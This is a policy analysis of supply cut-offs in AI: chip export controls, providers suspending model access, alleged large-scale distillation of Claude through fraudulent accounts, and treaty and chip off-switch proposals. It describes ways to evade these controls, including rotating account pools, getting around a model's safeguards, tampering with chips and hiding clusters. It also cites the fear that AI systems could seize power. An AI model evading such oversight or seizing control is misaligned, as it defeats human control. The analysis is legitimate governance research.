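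A licence also differs from a waiver of a penalty. The restriction already provides for licences, and a buyer who gets one may not have broken any rule. When President Reagan waived the Solarz Amendment for Pakistan, he excused a past attempt at illegal export, so Pakistan could conclude that the next attempt might also go unpunished. A Chinese company that sees a competitor get a licence learns that it may be able to buy chips legally, but not what would happen if it smuggled them.

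Licences can strengthen deterrence, because a company that can buy chips legally gains less from smuggling and has a legal supply to lose. But if officials grant a licence to a buyer they know has broken the rules, without requiring it to correct the breach, other buyers would have good reason to see the licence as a pardon.

### Whether the changes weaken the threat

Since 2023 the rules have changed direction several times.

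| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, but never enforced |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS considers some chip sales to China case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | BIS says subsidiaries needed licences all along | Tighter |
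| November 2026 | BIS limits remote access and adds five countries, and repeals the Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

The government describes the November rule as a continuation of its policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's name for AI, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. In remarks reported in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, President Trump called selling less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing". On this view, the United States has consistently restricted the best chips and sold others. But the BIS press release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within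 the government.

The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule amid protests from suppliers and allied governments. Nvidia and AMD did not comment to Reuters on the May guidance. Law firms that advise the industry have been more open about the November rule. They complain mainly that companies must check their customers' customers and may face penalties for arrangements that had seemed legal. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that the ban on renting computing power to China had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing.

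McGuire argues that the government was too lenient because the May 2025 decision allowed Chinese companies to buy the chips that the controls were meant to deny them. The two criticisms are compatible, because an unclear rule can let some companies make purchases it should have blocked and expose others to penalties they had no reason to expect.

The changes are weaker evidence that US threats lack credibility than Pakistan's waivers were, because they do not show that the United States would forgive a proven breach. They do more damage to the promise that a buyer who follows the rules will keep its supply. Suppose a buyer would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if cut off, and that the supplier catches and cuts off half of all cheats. Let q be the chance that the buyer will lose its supply anyway because the rules change. The expected loss from cheating is then (1 − q) × 0.5 × 40. This is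 20 when q is zero and 15 when q is 25%, both enough to deter cheating. When q is above 50%, the expected loss falls below 10, and the buyer does better by cheating.

A Chinese developer that rents its chips abroad may now estimate that q is quite high, while a company in a country the rules have never singled out has less reason to worry. BIS can lower that estimate while keeping its limits by deciding licence applications before the deadline and saying how it will treat past rentals. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing operators need their licences.

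## Cutting off access to AI models

American AI companies control access to their models and can end it without waiting for a government. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accuse Chinese developers of using that access to copy what the models can do.

### What a supplier can take back

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on computers that they or their cloud partners run. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers but not the weights. If the company closes a customer's account, that customer's next request fails.

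Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users then run the model on their own machines, so the developer cannot cut them off by closing an account. The developer can withhold newer versions or sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot recall the files or stop others from copying them.

| Supply | What the buyer keeps after a cut-off | When the buyer feels it |
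|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Fuel already delivered | When the fuel runs out, which at Tarapur in 1980 would have taken over two years |
| AI chips | Working chips | When it needs replacements or wants to expand |
| A model the developer runs | Saved answers | At once |
| Downloaded weights | The whole model | Only when it wants a newer version |

Closing a company's account does not take back the model's answers that the company has already saved. Those answers matter a great deal if the company wanted them as training data, but little if it used the model to write its software.

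### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a business over one violation, which it does not have to prove. It may act if it "reasonably believes" that the business, or any one of its users, is breaking the usage policy or building a competing product. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for what the customer loses during the suspension.

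Ending the contract for a breach takes longer than suspending service. The breach must be material, and the customer gets thirty days' notice and a chance to correct it. But a suspension has no maximum length, so a customer could spend those thirty days without the service. Anthropic can also end any contract on thirty days' notice without alleging a breach.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 had much the same structure. OpenAI could suspend a customer that "violates the Agreement or OpenAI Policies", without prior notice where necessary, and would help restore access after verifying that the problem was fixed. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had allowed suspension only for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, so the 2025 agreement lowered the threshold to a single violation of any size. OpenAI has since updated the agreement, effective January 2026, according to ConductAtlas,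 a service that tracks such documents.

A business that disputes a suspension by Anthropic must allow 45 days for talks before starting arbitration, although it may ask a court for an urgent order. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed 60 days for talks. Individual users of OpenAI's products have a right to appeal, as ConductAtlas' *User Right to Appeal Suspension or Termination* records, but OpenAI itself decides whether they broke the rules. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* compares Anthropic's help pages and finds no general promise to warn a business first. It cites a report that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost more than 60 Claude accounts after a notice that the startup called vague.

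Anthropic's terms also provide that a delay in enforcing a right does not waive it, so Anthropic can overlook one breach and keep its legal right to act on the next. Pakistan's experience suggests, however, that customers will pay more attention to what Anthropic does than to its terms.

### The distillation campaigns

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic complains that competitors did this to Claude without permission, from a country where Anthropic does not sell it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

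By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five developers, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
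| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total, but the campaigns covered different periods. If Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns ran for the full three months, Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek about 860,000 and Moonshot 250,000. None of these figures measures how much a competing model learned.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the named companies with "high confidence". For MiniMax, it relied on request metadata, infrastructure indicators and a match with the company's public product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because the records belong to Anthropic. The September findings also show why attribution is hard. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and some of the traffic used credentials stolen from legitimate customers,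 so an account's owner may have had nothing to do with the requests.

Closing accounts one at a time did little. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, so closing one would have removed about 0.03% of its access. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In a separate case, a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell regained access within days of being banned. The loss (L in the formula for deterrence) is small if the buyer can return under another name. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together.

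Distillation happens gradually, unlike the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A supplier that notices early can limit how much a competitor collects, but it can't recover what the competitor has already collected.

### The accusation against Moonshot

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions, Semafor reported. K3's abilities had set off a fall in American technology shares the week before. According to VOA, OpenAI reported stopping an attempt to copy its models' hidden reasoning, and traced some of that activity to people with ties to Moonshot.

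Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, The Business Times reports. This denial does not rule out the accusation, because Moonshot could have improved its architecture and also trained on Claude's answers.

The American account also has a weak point, which is that Moonshot had little time to use Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 the same month. In September Anthropic named Opus, an older family of Claude models, as the main target of Moonshot's campaign. The White House may have had other evidence, but the published evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is stronger than the published evidence that it used Fable.

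No sanctions for distillation seem to have followed by early December. The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between the accusation and its listing of Megaspeed in November. That listing also covered an Alibaba subsidiary, but not for copying models. Neither The Business Times in late November nor VOA on 3 December mentioned sanctions against Moonshot. The new limits on rented computing power will probably hurt Moonshot more than most, but they apply equally to Chinese developers that have never distilled anything.

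### Whether the countermeasures slowed anyone

The best evidence that cutting off access has an effect is the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, but this evidence is weak. Two anonymous people told Reuters about the delay in late November, and only one attributed it even partly to safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately respond. In the same week, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size, so the company was still making progress.

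Another anonymous source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, a cut-off by two suppliers partly shifted the distillation to two others, much as France took over supplying Tarapur's fuel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect the later stages of training, which developers use to refine a model between major releases.

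These delays, if the sources are right, are better evidence for technical defences than for punishment. Anthropic has made Claude's answers less useful as training data and blocks requests that look like distillation. Both measures reduce the buyer's gain from cheating (G), whether or not anyone later penalises the buyer. Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it considered less protected.

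### Anthropic's cut-off of OpenAI

On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude, in the most prominent cut-off between American competitors. According to WIRED's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. It called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar.

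OpenAI replied that its use was standard in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI said it used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements.

Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear how broad this exception was. The exception covers much of what OpenAI said it had been doing, so the dispute is about the purpose of the tests. OpenAI can compare two models to find out which is safer, but it may not be allowed to use the same comparison to improve a competing product, even though an engineer could run one test for both reasons.

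Schelling would have disliked this trigger because it depends on intentions rather than visible acts. Anthropic was also judging a competitor that was preparing a major release. Its reading may still have been right, since its terms did forbid using Claude to build competing products, but a customer in OpenAI's position has little reason to trust a competitor's finding. An automatic rule would not have helped, because someone at Anthropic would still have had to decide what counted as building a competing product.

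Keeping the exception was sensible. Developers find weaknesses in one another's models by testing them, which benefits users. A rule that ended all access after any breach would have ended that testing.

### Exclusion by ownership

A month later Anthropic excluded a whole class of customers regardless of their behaviour. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies controlled from places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. The ban covers any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the decision as a first for an American AI company.

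Ownership is usually easier to establish than the purpose of a test, and the rule does not require Anthropic to accuse anyone. It also removes the risk that a firm behaves well for a year and is then forced to hand over what it has. But a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company could lose access after keeping every rule, and could regain it only by changing its owners. The announcement made no exception for existing customers. Anthropic promises in its current terms that changes "will not apply retroactively". This stops it from judging customers' past conduct under new rules, but does not guarantee them future access.

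The rule also weakens deterrence, because a buyer that will lose its supply whatever it does loses nothing more by cheating. The developers Anthropic accuses of distillation were Chinese and had no legal access to Claude to lose, so closing their accounts interrupts their use of the model but hardly penalizes them. Any deterrent has to threaten something else they value, such as their access to chips or foreign markets.

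### The suspension of June 2026

Customers who have done nothing wrong can quickly lose access to an AI model, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

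The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests showed weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

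Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have been right to act before it knew how serious the flaw was. The suspension was also easy to reverse. But it cut off American customers whom the order did not cover, because the supplier could not tell them apart from the customers it did cover. A company enforcing its own rules against distillation has the same problem when several organisations share accounts.

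### Whether suspension should be automatic

Automatic suspension is more attractive for AI models than for fuel or chips because access can be cut and restored quickly. A wrongly suspended customer can regain access within minutes of a correction, and many can switch to another provider in the meantime. Mistaken suspensions still do harm. After a software bug caused OpenAI to wrongly suspend accounts, users described broken products and automated replies that rejected their appeals almost immediately, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*.

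The length of the suspension affects how much evidence is needed to justify it. Suppose a one-day suspension does 1 unit of harm to an honest customer and prevents 4 units if the customer is distilling. By the test used for Megaspeed, it is justified when the chance of distillation is above 20%. If the suspension instead lasts for the 45 days that must pass before arbitration, the harm to an honest customer rises to 45. The harm prevented might rise only to 8, because a distiller soon finds other accounts. The suspension is then justified only when the chance of distillation is above about 85%. These figures are invented, but a longer suspension should require stronger evidence wherever cheats can regain access more easily than honest businesses can.

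This supports suspending suspicious accounts automatically, as long as a person reviews each case within a day or two and the supplier needs stronger evidence to extend the suspension. The trigger should be something the supplier can see. Anthropic already has a rule like this. If an account shows signs of abuse, its holder may have to verify their identity, and loses access if they fail. A customer whose credentials were stolen can pass that check and get the account back.

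The case is much weaker for automatically banning a named company, especially a competitor. If Anthropic wrongly suspends a rival, it loses some fees but may gain more from the rival's difficulties, and its terms spare it from paying for the damage. An outside reviewer who could see the evidence in confidence and rule within days would make such a ban more credible than a stricter clause would. Governments would need the same review before tying sanctions to a supplier's findings. Otherwise, a company could lose its chips as well as its access to the model because of a competitor's private judgement.

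## Proposals for automatic cut-offs in AI agreements

An international agreement could have someone other than rival companies judge whether a breach has occurred. Governments have not agreed to limit AI development, but researchers have drafted several agreements that would, mostly by controlling compute, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A developer or country that broke the limits would lose access to new chips, or permission to run the ones it had.

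### The pause button and the Secure Chips Agreement

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a worldwide system to stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. It would set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a training run, and mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting figure.

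*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT and built on the current chip controls. A country would have to follow the safety rules of a new International AI Agency to import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

| | Pause button | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A training run exceeds the limit, or an owner tampers with a chip or moves it somewhere forbidden | A country lacks a finding that it complies with the agency's rules |
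| Who decides | Nobody, if the chip halts the run itself; otherwise a national regulator or treaty body | The participating countries, with the agency monitoring compliance |
| Penalty | Revoked compute licences, chips that deactivate themselves, trade restrictions | No large shipments of advanced chips |
| Way back | The developer asks for a new licence | The participating countries reassess the country once it complies |

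The pause button is only partly automatic. A chip that counts its own calculations could halt a run at the limit without anyone deciding to, but officials would still have to renew licences and governments would still have to impose trade restrictions. Some penalties would rise in steps, so a cloud company that failed to check its customers might first pay a fine and later lose access or face prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify what a developer must correct before it gets a new licence, or how long the regulator may take to decide.

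Under Belfield's plan, a country would get no large chip shipments until it had a finding in its favour, much as the Pressler Amendment stopped aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. A deadlock over the AI agency's rules would therefore leave the country without new chips, whereas nuclear supplies to South Korea continued when the IAEA board made no finding on it in 2004.

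Belfield expects the threat of a cut-off to stay strong because new chips soon outperform old ones, so a country could not build up a useful reserve as India planned to do with reactor fuel. The country's existing chips would keep working, though. Belfield also accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

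Within each country, regulators would halt any large training run that broke the rules, such as one the developer had not announced. Sanctions would then depend on how much the developer was to blame. Separating the halt from the punishment makes sense because officials can stop a run before they know whether the breach was deliberate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The penalties would not be automatic. Governments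 would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

Any limit on compute also has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same models out of reach, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise the limit regularly. Each revision would retroactively tighten the rules for developers that bought their chips under the old limit. An agreement could soften this by including a public schedule of reductions from the start, although nobody can predict the rate of progress exactly.

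### Chips that need a renewed licence

An export ban does nothing about chips that have already arrived. Sending them a signal to switch off would not be reliable either, because the owner could shield them and disconnect them from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to continue. Thousands of small security circuits, spread across the chip, would each work roughly as follows:

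1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it returns a digitally signed licence for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance of computing.
4. The allowance runs down as the chip works. At zero, the circuit stops performing a small but essential operation, and the chip's results become useless.

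To get around this, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip those circuits control. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

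With a licence, supply ends unless somebody renews it, so delay hurts the buyer. An export ban has the opposite effect, because officials must establish a breach and act on it before supply ends. Snapback worked like a licence in this respect, since UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. If Megaspeed's chips had needed monthly licences, an official would have had to decide every month whether to keep them running.

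The same feature makes mistakes and breakdowns more harmful. If the licensing system fails, honest users lose the use of their chips along with cheats. In the off-switch design, the allowance appears to start at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a data centre recovering from a power cut would need fresh approval to resume work. Longer licences would make failures less disruptive but delay the cut-off. With a 30-day licence, a developer could keep training for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. A one-day licence would shorten that delay to a day at most, but a two-day fault in the licensing system would then stop every user.

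Sharing control among governments can also make missed renewals more likely. Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If five governments must all approve each monthly renewal, and each independently fails to respond 1% of the time, the chance of at least one missed renewal in a year is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If any three approvals are enough, the chance falls to about 0.01%. Requiring unanimity would also let any one government shut down the chips, whereas in the Nuclear Suppliers Group any one government can block a joint cut-off. Ansari expects many chip-importing countries to reject remote shutdown however well it works, because it would give chip-making countries so much power over them.

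A complete shutdown can also stop other jobs on the same system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls it too drastic for this reason and favours limiting a chip only when necessary. Another design that Ansari discusses would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. That would let an operator save its work, but a service that needs quick answers would still be unusable.

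### What works now

Ansari rates twenty ways of controlling AI hardware by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies can already close a customer's account, governments can refuse export licences, and inspectors can visit data centres. Off-switches and remote shutdown still need research. Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts is speculative. There is no prototype, and it is not settled what would happen if one of the governments did not respond.

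Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. That makes five and a half to eight years in all. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software version could reach existing chips within a year, but a capable owner could tamper with it.

Detection of AI training is not yet reliable enough to trigger a penalty on its own. In tests with cooperative cloud customers, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their training. If the software were right 95% of the time for every kind of work and checked 1,000 large computing jobs, 10 of which were AI training, it would flag about 59, roughly 50 of them wrongly. Even a correct flag would show only that someone was training a model, which is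 usually legal. Power use is another possible signal, since large training runs draw a lot of electricity for long periods, but Ansari found no published figure for how often it gives false alarms.

A cruder method needs no new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that once an agreement has gathered chips into monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole building. They expect this to remain reliable when subtler checks fail.

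Finding the chips outside those facilities is the weakest part of the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. That is 625 times as many as Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. The research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites in public sources, located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the ownership of the other millions is less certain. Informants and sales records could reveal more, but small hidden sites leave few traces.

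A cut-off can miss some of a developer's chips. A regulator can revoke the licences of the chips it knows about while a hidden cluster of older chips, which have no off-switches, keeps running. The penalty could then fall mainly on the developer's ordinary customers.

### What existing laws do instead

Current laws on leading AI developers set much milder penalties. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Neither state takes away a developer's compute. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which should make breaches easier to detect.

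The United States has no general federal AI licence that a violator could lose. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models and stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would therefore face criticism but no legal penalty, unless it had also broken a law. Business Standard's *US AI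 accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company's own directors may well be the first to find a breach.

The government can still stop a model quickly by other means. In June 2026, its export order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter did not accuse Anthropic of any breach. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow flaw.

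The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the terms for lifting the order came out of later talks. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic did not meet these commitments, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default, Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

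The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, says this amounts to a licensing regime that Congress has not explicitly authorized. Developers therefore face small fines for breaking published rules and a possible shutdown under unpublished ones, so they have little guidance on which conduct would bring the harshest penalty.

### A late report and a hidden training run

Suppose a developer serves 20 million people and trains new models in the same data centres. The law requires it to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it files one report two days late. Six months later, inspectors discover that it has hidden a training run above the legal limit.

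Under an automatic rule, any breach suspends the developer's compute licence for 90 days. A graduated rule bases the response on how serious the breach is, so a serious breach skips the early steps.

| Breach | Automatic cut-off | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | 20 million people lose the service for 90 days | The developer pays a small fine and the service continues |
| Hidden run | Training stops, and 20 million people lose the service for another 90 days | Training stops at once, inspectors lock the new model, and the service continues under supervision |

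The automatic rule would also discourage the developer from reporting an incident at all once it has missed the deadline. Suppose a cut-off means a loss of 100 for the developer, and the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering an incident that the developer conceals. Reporting late brings a certain loss of 100, while concealment brings an average loss of 30, so the developer does better to say nothing, and the regulator will probably never learn what went wrong. If the graduated rule sets a penalty of 1 for a late report and 40 for concealment, the average loss from concealment is 12 and the developer does better to report.

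A developer that expects to lose its licence over a late report has little more to lose by hiding a training run. A graduated rule reserves a heavy penalty for more serious violations.

Still, a graduated rule would fail if it treated the hidden run as a second offence and only raised the fine, because the developer would keep the model it had gained by cheating. Inspectors therefore have to lock or destroy the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest making this easier with chips that encrypt a model during training so that nobody can use it elsewhere without approval. The technology is not ready, and it would not help if the developer had trained on older chips.

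Keeping the service open is also risky, because chips used to answer users' questions can train models too, and this developer has already lied about its training. If inspectors cannot tell the two uses apart, they may have to stop both. They could first give users a few days to move to another provider, as long as the chips cannot finish a dangerous training run in that time.

Exposing the hidden run depends more on employees' willingness to speak up than on the company's. An engineer who knows one report will shut down the whole service, and perhaps the company, has a strong reason to stay silent. Under the graduated rule, the report would end the run, and some managers might lose their jobs. The regulator could also reduce the fine for a company that discovers a forbidden run and reports it promptly, provided the company still loses the model.

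### When the harm could be irreversible

Graduated penalties rely on developers learning from the first penalty. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems could become capable enough to take power from humanity permanently, and note that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If one training run could produce such a system, a warning after the first offence would come too late.

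They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Before a dangerous model exists, a regulator only has to control large training runs, but afterwards it has to control every computer that might run a copy. If a committee had to examine the evidence before supplies were cut off, the training run could finish first.

A false alarm does much less harm than a missed breach, which is a good reason to halt a run first and investigate afterwards. A developer can usually resume a halted run from a saved copy, so it loses only time and money, but nobody can be sure of recovering a finished model that has spread. By the test applied to Megaspeed, if a week's halt does 1 unit of harm to an honest developer but prevents 999 units when there is a breach, a 0.1% chance of a breach is enough to justify the halt.

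It could also justify stopping almost anyone. If monitors wrongly halted 1% of honest projects each week, about 41% of those running for a year would be halted at least once. Some developers would respond by hiding their chips from regulators. The trigger should therefore be something inspectors can measure or see, such as a run that crosses the compute limit, a tampered chip or a locked door at a data centre.

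The argument supports an immediate halt to the suspected training run much more strongly than a long ban on everything the developer does. Halting the run keeps the developer from finishing the model, and the regulator can decide on the punishment later. But if the dangerous model is already in service, its 20 million users would also have to lose access at once.
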